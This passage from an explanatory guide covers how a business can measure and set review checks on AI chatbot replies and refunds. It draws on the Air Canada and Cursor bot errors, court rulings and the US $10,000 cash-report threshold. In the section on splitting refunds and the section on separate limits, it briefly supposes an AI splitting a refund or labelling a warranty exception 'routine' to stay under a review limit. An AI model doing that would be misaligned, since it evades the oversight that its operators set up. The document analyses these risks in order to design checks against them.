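Lawyers have since moved from keywords to machine learning trained on reviewers' decisions, and now to generative AI. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of the two newer methods, using tools from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The generative AI tool labeled each document according to written instructions. The machine-learning tool ranked documents for a team of reviewers (24 people, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*).

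This task was more like finding faults than the 1985 task was. According to a summary on Conventus Law, a document in this study had to contain evidence about compliance with the law, and merely mentioning opioids or drug promotion wasn't enough. Lawyers call documents that meet such a test "responsive".

An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive ones. Measured against the expert's decisions, the generative AI had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the machine-learning review had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Many headlines reported this as a clear win for generative AI.

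Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and found that the AI's recall figure counts every document it selected, while the machine-learning figure counts only documents that the software selected and a junior lawyer then accepted. Those lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no process that gave them the final decision could have had a recall much above 66%, even with perfect software. The table shows recall with both tools counted the same way.

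| Documents counted as found | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the tool selected | 88% | 97.2% |
| Only what a junior lawyer also accepted | 59.5% | 64% |

The machine-learning tool does slightly better than the AI in both rows of the table, but the headlines compared the AI's 88% with the machine-learning review's 64%.

The machine-learning tool reached 97.2% by selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the whole set. If the expert's sample is typical, about 9% of those were responsive, a much lower precision than the AI's. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over or checking that many documents would usually cost too much. Their better evidence is that a different machine-learning method, trained on only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, roughly matched the generative AI at both of the AI's settings. The two have published on this method since 2016 and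 so have a stake in its success. The study also covers a single case, and with only 73 responsive documents in the sample, the AI's true recall could be from 78% to 94%.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI replies. The invented shop's rule flags 120 of 200 faults, a recall of 60%. If reviewers stopped only 66% of the flagged faults, they would catch about 79, or 40% of the total. A vendor could then advertise a tool that flags 55% of the faults as an improvement on the shop's 40%, even though the existing rule flags 60%. The shop should compare either the faults each method flags or the faults reviewers stop when using each method.

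### Why the review queue cannot show recall

The review queue contains only the replies the rule flagged, so it doesn't show how many faults the rule missed. The table shows three versions of the invented shop that differ only in how many faults go out unflagged each day.

| Replies in the queue | Faults in the queue | Precision | Faults missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 120 | 6.7% | 0 | 100% |
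| 1,800 | 120 | 6.7% | 80 | 60% |
| 1,800 | 120 | 6.7% | 480 | 20% |

The manager would see the same queue in all three cases. Reading it more carefully, or for a whole year, would not help the manager tell them apart. The lawyers in 1985 were in this position, and their recall matched the bottom row.

### Estimating the misses from a sample

The manager can estimate how much the rule misses by having people check a random sample of the 8,200 replies it doesn't flag. Lawyers call the share of misses among unflagged items "elusion". *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, an article by the team behind the Redgrave study, describes measuring elusion as a familiar practice.

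Suppose reviewers check 400 unflagged replies against the shop's records and find 4 faults. At that 1% rate, the day's 8,200 unflagged replies would contain 82 missed faults. The estimated recall is 120 ÷ (120 + 82), or 59%, close to the true 60%. At three minutes a reply, the check takes 20 hours.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 4 faults. Another sample of 400 might easily contain 2 or 7. A standard 95% range for 4 in 400 runs from about 0.27% to 2.5%, which means between 22 and 208 missed faults and a recall of roughly 37% to 85%. That rules out the top and bottom rows of the table above, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a small change to the word list has helped. With four times as many replies and 16 faults, the recall range would narrow to about 47% to 72%, but the checking would take 80 hours. The shop could spread the work by checking 80 unflagged replies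 every working day, which takes four hours and gives a sample of 400 each week and 1,600 every four weeks.

A sample with no faults still lets the manager estimate an upper limit on the fault rate. If a share *p* of the unflagged replies is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so after a clean sample the manager can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a clean sample of 300, that limit is about 1%.

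At the invented shop, a rate of 1% would mean 82 missed faults a day and a recall of 59%, so the shop can't conclude from 300 clean replies that its rule catches even two-thirds of the faults. To show that the rule misses no more than about 8 a day, a recall of 94%, the shop would need 3,000 clean replies in a row.

### Mistakes by the people who check the sample

The calculation assumes that reviewers judge the sample correctly, but the recall estimate still holds if they overlook the same share of faults in the queue and the sample. If they overlook a third in each, both numbers shrink by a third and the estimated recall stays at 59%. The estimate is wrong if they review one more carefully than the other. A reviewer who knows that a reply comes from the unflagged pile may expect it to be fine and skim it, which makes recall look too high. Blair and Maron avoided this by not telling the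 lawyers which documents came from the samples. The shop could do the same by holding its 80 sampled drafts each day and putting them in the queue without a label. Reviewers could then also correct any faults they find before the customer sees them.

Marking sound replies as faulty distorts the result more, because nearly all of the sampled replies are sound. If reviewers make this mistake on 1% of the sound replies, a sample of 400 will appear to contain 8 faults instead of 4, and the estimated recall will drop from 59% to 42%. Reviewers often disagree. In the Redgrave study, the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had accepted as responsive. A second reviewer should therefore check every sampled reply that the first marks as faulty, which adds only a few minutes of work.

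### Looking where misses are likely

A shop can also search for misses as Blair and Maron did, by sampling the unflagged replies most likely to contain them. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,200 unflagged replies mention a sum of money without using any listed word, and that 40 of the 80 missed faults are among them. A sample of 200 from this group would find about 8 faults, compared with about 2 in a sample of 200 from all the unflagged replies. The manager could learn far more from the 8 faults about which phrases the list lacks.

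They would not give the true recall, however. Counting only the 40 misses in that group gives 120 ÷ 160, or 75%, which is too high for the same reason that Blair and Maron's 20% was a ceiling. To correct this, the shop has to sample the other 7,200 unflagged replies too, estimate the misses in each group separately and add the estimates. It could spend most of its review time on the replies that mention money, as long as it keeps checking a smaller random sample of the rest. Only that sample could reveal a fault on a subject nobody at the shop had thought of.

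## Two wrong chatbot answers, from Air Canada and Cursor, tested against the rule

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds, and in 2025 the support bot for Cursor, a code editor, made up a login policy. Enough of both answers is public to work out by reasoning whether a rule like the invented shop's would have flagged them. There is no sign that either company used such a rule, and nobody knows what a reviewer would have done with a flagged reply. Errors that a rule stops rarely reach the press, so well-known errors like these are a poor guide to how often rules work.

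### A refund after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. Moffatt later took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), quotes part of the chatbot's reply.

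According to the reply, passengers who "have already travelled" could still claim the lower fare if they filled in the airline's "Ticket Refund Application form" within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 that day and a return ticket for C$845.38 five days later. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the first day but didn't learn of the mistake. The employee said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could apply for it retroactively. Moffatt applied on November 17 and spent nearly three months trying to get the money. In February 2023 another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said only that the airline had noted the problem so that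 it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada told the tribunal it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

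On February 14, 2024, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which made it liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the decision contains two mistakes in addition.)

### Rulings since 2024

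The decision is almost three years old and comes from a small-claims body, but lawyers still use it as a starting point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha did so in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (October 2026), when they asked whether a South African company would be liable for its chatbot.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on May 12, 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. The company's chatbot had called its two managing directors medical specialists. Neither had the qualification, and two of the three specialist titles it gave them don't exist.

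Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected both arguments and banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court has allowed an appeal. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision by mid-June, according to its article *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

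Courts have also ruled on AI products that answer general questions, with different results. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defense that "users can check for themselves", much as Rivers had. Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International.

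In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China cleared the developer of an AI that made up a university campus. Song and Wang explain that the developer had taken reasonable care and warned users about errors. A company whose bot misstates its refund policy probably has a weaker case, because the company wrote the policy and could have checked the answer against it.

### The Air Canada answer under three rules

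The invented shop's list contains "refund", "warranty" and "guarantee". The chatbot's reply includes "Refund" in the name of a form, so a keyword rule that ignores capitalization would have flagged it, but only by luck. The false part is the offer to people who have already traveled, and the rule would have missed it if the chatbot had written "our online form" instead of the form's name. A manager cleaning up the list might also have told the software to ignore that name, since standard text like this causes many false alarms.

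A money threshold would have missed the reply. The part Rivers quotes contains no sum of money, only the 90-day deadline. Moffatt phoned the airline that day to find out how big the discount was, so the rest of the reply probably contained no sum either. Even if it had included the C$380 fare, a $500 limit would not have flagged it. A rule that requires both a keyword and a sum above the limit would have missed it too.

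Thresholds do better when a bot names a large sum. In the Hangzhou case, according to Sixth Tone, the AI told the user it would pay 100,000 yuan ($14,400) for its mistake, and almost any limit would have flagged that. But a bot can promise a lot of money without naming a sum. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a chat assistant that offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000.

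### Why the match would help little at an airline

People often write to airlines about refunds, so the word "refund" is weak evidence that a reply is wrong. Suppose an airline's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 are faulty and 4,000 contain "refund". Even if all 100 faulty replies contained the word, only 2.5% of the flagged replies (100 ÷ 4,000) would be faulty, compared with 1% of all replies. Whatever the error rate, a rule that flags 40% of all replies can't make a flagged reply more than 2.5 times as likely to be faulty as an average one.

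At three minutes a reply, reviewers would need 200 hours a day to check the 4,000 flagged replies. At $25 an hour, that would cost $5,000 a day, several times what Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. But the error cost more than the award, which doesn't cover staff time, bad publicity or the effect on any other passengers who got the same answer.

The reviewer would also have had to notice the mistake. Someone who read only the reply would have had little reason to doubt it, because it named the airline's form, gave a precise deadline and linked to the right page. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to open the link and look for the rule about completed trips.

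### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of the editor Cursor found that logging in on one machine ended their session on another. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", whom the user took for a person. Sam wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI bot that had made up the policy. It gave the same explanation to several customers, according to a New York Times excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

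The user posted about the answer on Reddit, where others took it as official. Many programmers work on more than one machine, and several announced they were canceling. According to Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the original poster had already canceled and said their workplace was "purging it completely". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, but there is no public count of customers who left.

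Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, wrote, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report that traced the logouts to a bug affecting slow connections. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the user and began labeling AI replies to support emails. A label may make customers more skeptical, but it doesn't stop a false reply from being sent.

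The quoted sentence contains none of the invented shop's three keywords, none of the four that the manager added later, and no sum of money. The keyword rule, the money threshold and the two combined would all have missed it. A rule that searched customers' messages for "refund" or "cancel" would probably have flagged a message only when customers wrote to say they were leaving.

Anysphere could have added "device" or "subscription" to a keyword list afterward, but a company that sells software by subscription uses those words constantly, and the next invented policy might be about something else.

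Aesthetify made this kind of repair. After the complaint, it told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and added a keyword filter to remove the word from replies. All three false replies used the plural, "Fachärzte", which a literal search for "Facharzt" would miss because of the umlaut. The filter presumably covers both forms, since the court accepted that the chatbot could no longer make the false claims. But Aesthetify had also employed actual specialists, and the filter would remove true statements about them too.

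The court treated the repair as evidence against Aesthetify. Because the company had changed the chatbot's answers so easily, the court found that it clearly had control over them.

Many other routine statements can get a company into trouble without matching the shop's three-word list. The law firm Revision Legal gives six examples, including "There are no additional fees" and "You qualify for our premium tier." The list matches none of them, not even "Your order is fully refundable."

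### Comparing the reply with the policy

Both bots made false statements about their company's policy, so the most direct check is to compare each draft with the current policy text. An AI model could find the relevant text for each policy statement in the draft and decide whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. A person would see only the drafts that fail this check.

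This check should have caught the Air Canada answer. The reply allowed claims after travel, but the policy page ruled them out. The reply linked to that page, so the software would have needed little searching to find it.

The Cursor answer is harder to catch, because Anysphere had no device policy for the bot to contradict. A reviewer would see the draft only if the check flagged every policy statement that the text doesn't support, not just contradictions. The reviewer might still have approved it. Anysphere had just changed how it secured sessions, so a security rule would have sounded plausible, and the reviewer would have had to ask the engineers to learn about the bug.

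A chatbot can give wrong answers even when it has been given accurate text. Aesthetify told the court that its chatbot had learned only from material such as the company's website and FAQs, and the two sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications.

A simpler check flags any policy statement without a source. The sentence from Cursor's bot has no source, so this check would have flagged it unless the rest of the email included one. But it would have passed the Air Canada answer, which linked to the correct page but contradicted it.

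| Check | Air Canada answer | Cursor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "refund", "warranty" or "guarantee" | Flagged | Missed |
| Names a sum above the limit | Missed | Missed |
| Contains a keyword and a sum above the limit | Missed | Missed |
| Contradicts the policy text | Flagged | Missed |
| States a policy without a source | Missed | Flagged |
| States a policy that the text doesn't support | Flagged | Flagged |

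The table assumes that the software recognizes both sentences as statements of policy. A word list might miss the quoted sentence from Cursor's bot, because it doesn't contain "policy", "rule" or "allowed". None of these checks would catch a false statement about a single order, such as the one about the $245 refund, because only the payment records can disprove it.

### What the checks would cost

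Suppose 3,000 of the invented shop's 10,000 daily replies state a policy. Checking each one against the policy text, at three minutes a reply, would take people 150 hours a day, compared with 90 hours for the three-word list.

If an AI model makes the comparison, people check only what it flags. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the 3,000 replies, and flags another 10% that are true but rest on unwritten rules. Reviewers would then spend 22.5 hours a day reading about 450 harmless drafts, in addition to reading any faulty ones the model finds. Both percentages are guesses, and a shop would have to measure its own. Writing down the missing rules would reduce the second group and would probably benefit the shop anyway.

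The shop also has to pay to run the model on every draft, and customers wait a little longer for each answer. The wait matters less for email, which Cursor's bot used, than for live chat. Someone must keep the policy text up to date. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and nobody changes the text, the check will pass wrong answers and flag correct ones.

Once the software has found the policy statements, a simple program can detect a missing source by checking whether the reply contains a link. But if the shop's bot doesn't normally cite sources, the check will flag all 3,000 replies, which take 150 hours to review, so the shop first has to get the bot to cite them. If it then does so in nine out of ten policy replies, 300 drafts remain, or 15 hours of work a day. This saves 7.5 hours compared with the model's check, but it misses errors like Air Canada's.

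Some errors take less work to find before customers use the bot. The court in Hamm held that Aesthetify should have expected questions about its doctors' qualifications and made sure the answers were correct before launch. An airline could just as easily expect customers to ask whether the bereavement fare applies after the flight. At three minutes per question, an employee could ask the bot 50 such questions and compare the answers with the policy in two and a half hours. Such a test would probably not have helped Anysphere, because customers had little reason to ask about logouts until the bug appeared.

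## Money thresholds: a refund limit and the $10,000 cash report

A money threshold would have missed both the Air Canada answer and the Cursor answer. Thresholds are more useful when an AI can pay refunds by itself and the firm wants a person to approve the large ones. A wrong $400 refund costs more than a wrong $20 one, so a shop with few reviewers should check the large refunds first. The right limit depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a check costs.

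### The calculation behind a refund limit

The expected loss from a refund is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is. Suppose the AI is about to pay a $200 refund, and there is a 2% chance that the customer has no right to it. The expected loss is $4, so a $3 check is worth making, assuming for now that the reviewer catches every error. For a $100 refund with the same chance of error, the expected loss is $2, so the check would cost more than it saves.

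A firm should therefore review a refund when

chance of error × loss if wrong > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the chance of error gives the limit:

loss if wrong > cost of review ÷ chance of error

If a review costs $3 and the chance of error is 2%, the limit is 3 ÷ 0.02, or $150. These figures fit the invented shop, where 2% of replies need checking. At $25 an hour, $3 pays for about seven minutes of review, compared with three for an ordinary reply, because the reviewer has to decide whether the customer should get the money at all. If reviewers missed half of the errors, each check would save half as much and the limit would double to $300.

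### One limit for different kinds of refund

The chance of error varies between refunds. Most are routine returns, such as an unused pan sent back within 30 days, and the AI is unlikely to get them wrong. Errors are more likely with warranty exceptions, in which the AI decides to pay for a product that the warranty doesn't clearly cover. The table shows how much the right limit changes with the chance of error if every check costs $3.

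| Kind of refund | Chance of error | Right limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | 0.5% | $600 |
| All refunds together | 2% | $150 |
| Warranty exception | 10% | $30 |

A shop that pays about five routine refunds for every warranty exception has an average error rate of roughly 2%. Its manager could calculate the $150 limit correctly from that average and still have a limit that suits neither routine refunds nor warranty exceptions.

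Under the $150 limit, a person checks a $400 routine refund with an expected loss of $2, but not a $100 warranty exception with an expected loss of $10. If the shop has 100 of each, it spends $300 on checks that prevent $200 of losses, and it loses $1,000 on the exceptions. The $1,300 total is more than the $1,200 it would lose by checking nothing. With separate limits, the shop would spend $300 checking the exceptions and accept the $200 loss on the routine refunds, for a total of $500.

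These sums show the single limit at its worst, because it leads to the wrong decision only for routine refunds between $150 and $600 and for exceptions between $30 and $150. All three limits lead to the same decision for a $20 refund or a $700 one.

A single limit is right if every refund has about the same chance of error, costs the same to check and, if wrong, loses the shop the full sum. It can also work if mistakes become more common as sums rise, because large refunds are then more likely to be wrong and lose more money when they are. It fails if mistakes are concentrated in small refunds. If 4% of $100 refunds are wrong but only 0.5% of $400 refunds are, the expected losses per refund are $4 and $2, so the shop should check the smaller ones.

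A shop has to measure these error rates, and low rates are hard to measure. If reviewers check 400 routine refunds and find 2 errors, the estimated rate is 0.5%, but the 95% range is about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the right limit could be anywhere from about $170 to $5,000. For warranty exceptions, 40 errors in 400 would put the limit between about $22 and $41. The shop can be fairly sure it should check most exceptions, even if it doesn't know exactly where to set the limit for routine refunds.

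### Losses that stay under the limit

When the AI repeats a warranty mistake, like the one about the blender, each reply stays under any sensible limit. If the AI gives 3,000 customers the wrong warranty term for a coffee grinder, and honoring it costs the shop $40 per customer, the mistake costs $120,000 in total, but each reply puts only $40 at stake.

These replies all repeat the same statement, so they are all right or all wrong, and one $3 check covers every customer. With a 2% chance of error, the expected loss from the statement is 2% of $120,000, or $2,400. The check would pay for itself even if only one such statement in 40,000 was wrong. Considered one at a time, the replies would not seem worth checking, because each has an expected loss of only 80 cents.

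Splitting a refund also gets around the limit. A $420 refund goes to review, but three refunds of $140 do not. A customer who knows the limit could ask for the money in three separate chats. An AI that can't complete a $420 refund might try smaller amounts to satisfy the customer. A split can also be innocent, as when a customer returns three pans from one order and the AI refunds each one separately.

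The threshold also fails if a reply names no sum, as in the offer of 80% off, or if the software misreads the sum. Software that ignores currencies would flag a refund of 15,000 yen (roughly $100) and pass one of £140 (more than $150). The sum in a reply can also be much smaller than the value of what the shop promises. "Just pay the $15 postage and we'll replace your mixer whenever it breaks" mentions only $15 but commits the shop to replacing a $300 mixer.

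A limit on payments also misses refunds that the AI wrongly refuses, because the amount paid is zero even if the customer should have received $400.

### The $10,000 cash report

US banking has used a fixed money threshold for more than fifty years. Banks, casinos and other financial businesses must file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The rule shows what happens when one sum is applied to millions of different cases, though it doesn't require a review in the sense used for AI replies, because nobody has to approve the transaction first.

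The fullest account of the $10,000 cash report is *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators but did not set a dollar threshold. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023.

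As prices rose, more ordinary transactions exceeded the $10,000 limit. Businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. The number reached 21.5 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Bank representatives told GAO that automated systems have also increased filings by finding more transactions to report, while the shift from cash to cards probably reduced them. But GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted limit would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

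A refund limit goes out of date in the same way. If reviewers' pay rises by 3% a year for ten years and the error rate stays the same, the shop's $150 limit should rise to about $200. If a new version of the AI halves the error rate, the right limit doubles immediately, and a shop that leaves it at $150 pays for a lot of useless checks.

### How many reports investigators open

Businesses filed more than 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and investigators had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Including the available data from those systems, GAO found that investigators opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during fiscal 2023.

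Neither figure measures the precision of the $10,000 rule, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, or read the main details on a results page without leaving a record. Investigators also search the collection as an archive, so a report can become useful years later, when the person named in it becomes a suspect. A shop's review queue has no such second use, so a held reply that nobody opens only delays the customer.

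GAO also compared which reports investigators opened in fiscal 2023. The rows by size cover reports filed from 2014 to 2023, and the rows by type of business cover those filed from 2019 to 2023.

| Reports | Share opened in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 3.4% |
| Under $50,000 | 2.2% |
| Filed by money services businesses, such as check cashers | 9.8% |
| Filed by casinos | 4.3% |
| Filed by banks and credit unions | 2.7% |

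Investigators were only about one and a half times as likely to open a report on a large sum as one on a smaller sum. A limit can still make sense, because large sums have a larger expected loss even if the chance that a report matters is similar at every size. Differences between types of business are a bigger problem for a single limit. Investigators were more than three and a half times as likely to open a report from a money services business as one from a bank. If the share of reports opened measured the chance that a report matters, and $10,000 were the right limit for banks, the formula would put the limit for money services businesses at about $2,800. This figure is only an illustration, because whether investigators open a report is a poor measure of whether it matters.

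Banks also file suspicious activity reports, when something about a transaction looks wrong. In fiscal 2025 they filed 4.8 million of these, compared with 21.5 million cash reports. About 12% of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency, the IRS, opened that year began with some kind of financial report. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. A suspicious activity report was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an IRS investigation. It also takes more work, because the bank has to describe the suspicious behavior in writing.

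### The cost of a report and the case for the current limit

FinCEN's estimates imply that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file, close to the $3 that a check costs in the invented shop. Some banks and credit unions told GAO that the real cost was between $10 and $81, because managers and compliance staff review the forms. For each report that somebody opens through the portal, filers spend about $63 if filing costs $3.40 and about $1,500 if it costs $81.

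GAO found that doubling the limit to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in fiscal 2023 by 65%. It recommended that FinCEN study which reports investigators rarely open, then reduce the number of unused reports by raising the limit or exempting more customers. Thirty years earlier, GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had concluded that the volume of reports made them difficult and expensive to analyze, and that the government could reduce it substantially without harming law enforcement.

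In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought raising the $10,000 limit would make it harder for them to fight crime. In February 2026, the IRS's criminal investigators supported this view with figures from their own investigations. The median cash report they used was for between $12,000 and $12,543 (IRS, 2026), and nearly half of the investigations had a main subject with a report under $20,000.

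These figures show that a higher limit would remove some reports that investigators use, but not that small reports are especially useful. About 65% of all reports are for $20,000 or less, so the median report used would be small even if investigators picked reports at random. Some of the subjects with a small report may also have had a large one. An estimated 90% of the agencies in GAO's survey could have used suspicious activity reports instead, although not all of them would have worked as efficiently. The figures also don't measure how many investigations would have failed without the small reports, and GAO found that few agencies track what the reports lead to.

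### Splitting deposits

People who want to avoid a cash report can split a deposit into smaller ones. In 1987 the Treasury responded by making banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the day, including those at different branches. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is also a federal crime, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. FinCEN told GAO that more than 500,000 such reports in 2023 concerned transactions below the limit.

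Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the limit and change their behavior to avoid it. Many added that this makes criminals easier to catch, because a series of deposits just below $10,000 looks suspicious. The number of reports can't measure how many people split deposits unnoticed. Some of the people banks report may be harmless, since bank staff said customers sometimes split a deposit only because they don't want to give their personal details.

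Adding up each day's cash transactions seems to catch much of what investigators use. According to the IRS, the main subject had a cash report in two-thirds of its fiscal 2025 investigations, and in 89.1% of those, at least one report combined several transactions from the same day. Some of those totals may have included a single payment over the limit, which would have required a report by itself.

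Calculating totals also takes a lot of work. A bank can't tell in the morning whether someone who deposits $3,000 will return with $8,000 in the afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it therefore starts recording who is making a deposit at $500. Casinos, which often have to identify players who aren't members, usually take 7 to 12 hours to review and add up a single day's reports. Totals can also group people who have no connection to each other. One bank had reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators find such reports hard to use.

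### Attempts to change the limit in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers and the Treasury considered raising the $10,000 limit in 2025 and 2026, but it was still in force in mid-September 2026. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (Loudermilk, 2026) would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. The bill had left a House committee by March. Community banks ask for the same figure in ICBA's *Joint Letter to Treasury Department on Raising SAR and CTR Thresholds*, arguing that the current limits cover far more transactions than the government intended.

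In July, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). She replied that the Treasury might do so. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering higher limits that depend on how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). This would move from one limit for everybody toward limits based on the chance that something is wrong.

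The government already sets a lower limit for certain money services businesses along the southwest border. A federal order described in PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* requires them to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000. An earlier order had started at $200. In September, Blankenship (2026) reported in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that the requirement applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

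### Separate limits for a shop

The invented shop could use the same idea and set a $600 limit for routine refunds and a $30 limit for warranty exceptions. The software then has to know which kind of refund it is looking at. If it relies on the AI's own description, an AI that calls a warranty exception "routine" raises the limit from $30 to $600. Purchase dates and warranty dates in the order records are safer evidence. (Where the software should enforce the limit is a separate question.)

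Each extra category also needs its own measured error rate and someone to keep the definition current. Banks can exempt some customers, such as other banks, government agencies and certain businesses, from cash reports. But large and regional banks told GAO they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. A shop would probably get most of the benefit from two or three categories, and twenty could take more work to maintain than they save.

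### Running totals per customer and per error

A running total is the usual answer to splitting. The shop could add up each customer's refunds over 30 days and review any refund that takes the total above $150. The first $140 refund would go out, but the second would bring the total to $280 and go to a reviewer. This limits the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the shop has already paid the first $140.

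A one-day total, like the one banks use, would miss three refunds on three different days. A 30-day total would catch them but also flag good customers who buy a lot. A café that returns $60 of goods every week would reach the limit in its third week. The total also has to include every account that shares a payment card or delivery address, or a customer could avoid the limit by opening a second account.

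A shop with separate limits can add up expected losses instead of dollar amounts. A routine $200 refund has an expected loss of $1, and a $25 warranty exception has an expected loss of $2.50. Neither reaches its own limit, but their combined expected loss is $3.50, so a $3 check is worthwhile if the reviewer can look at both at once.

To catch the wrong warranty term, the software has to keep a total for each statement instead of each customer. It multiplies the number of customers who have received the same answer by what the answer would cost if it were wrong. At $40 each, the total passes $150 with the fourth customer. A reviewer then checks the statement once, and if it is wrong, the shop can correct it before the other 2,996 customers ask.

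Somebody has to estimate the cost per customer, but the estimate can be far off without doing much harm. If the manager guesses $5 instead of $40, the check comes after 31 customers instead of four. Recognizing the same statement in different words, such as "covered until 2031" and "you have five years from today", is harder. An AI model could group replies by product and by what they tell the customer about coverage. Once a reviewer has approved a statement, the software can stop counting it until the policy changes.

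### Checking all large refunds and a sample of the rest

Auditors can't check every invoice in a company's accounts either, so they commonly examine every item above a certain value and a random sample of the smaller ones. Suppose the shop's AI pays 3,000 refunds in a week, of which 300 are above $150. Reviewers check all 300 before payment, at a cost of $900. The other 2,700 refunds average $50 and total $135,000.

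Auditors often choose the sample by value, a method called monetary unit sampling. The shop would list the small refunds in any order, keep a running total, and pick the refund containing each thousandth dollar, starting from a random point in the first thousand. This selects 135 refunds, which cost $405 to check. A $140 refund has a 14% chance of selection and a $20 refund a 2% chance, so reviewers spend most of their time on larger refunds, where mistakes cost more.

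Each selected refund represents $1,000 of payments. If three of them are completely wrong, the shop can estimate that it wrongly paid out about $3,000 that week, or 2.2% of the total. A refund that was only half wrong counts as $500. If reviewers find no mistakes, the rule of three applies, and the shop can be 95% confident that it wrongly paid out less than about $3,000.

Checking a sample of small refunds costs more than it directly saves. At a 2% error rate, even a $140 refund has an expected loss of only $2.80. The shop pays for these checks to learn the error rates it needs to set its limits. Reviewers can check the sample after the refunds have gone out, so customers don't have to wait.

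A random sample is also harder to evade than a limit. A customer who knows about the $150 limit can stay below it, but if they request three refunds of $140, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that a reviewer will see at least one in the random sample.

Sampling by value can't find mistakes that count as zero dollars, such as a false warranty statement or a wrongly refused refund. To find them, the shop also has to sample replies regardless of value, as it does when it estimates recall.

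## Putting the limit on the refund action instead of the text

A shop can apply its refund limit to the AI's refund requests instead of searching its replies for large sums. A reply may mention a sum, but sending the reply doesn't pay a refund. To do that, the AI has to make a tool call, which is a request to run a specific function with details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software receives the request and makes the payment, so a rule can check the exact amount before any money moves.

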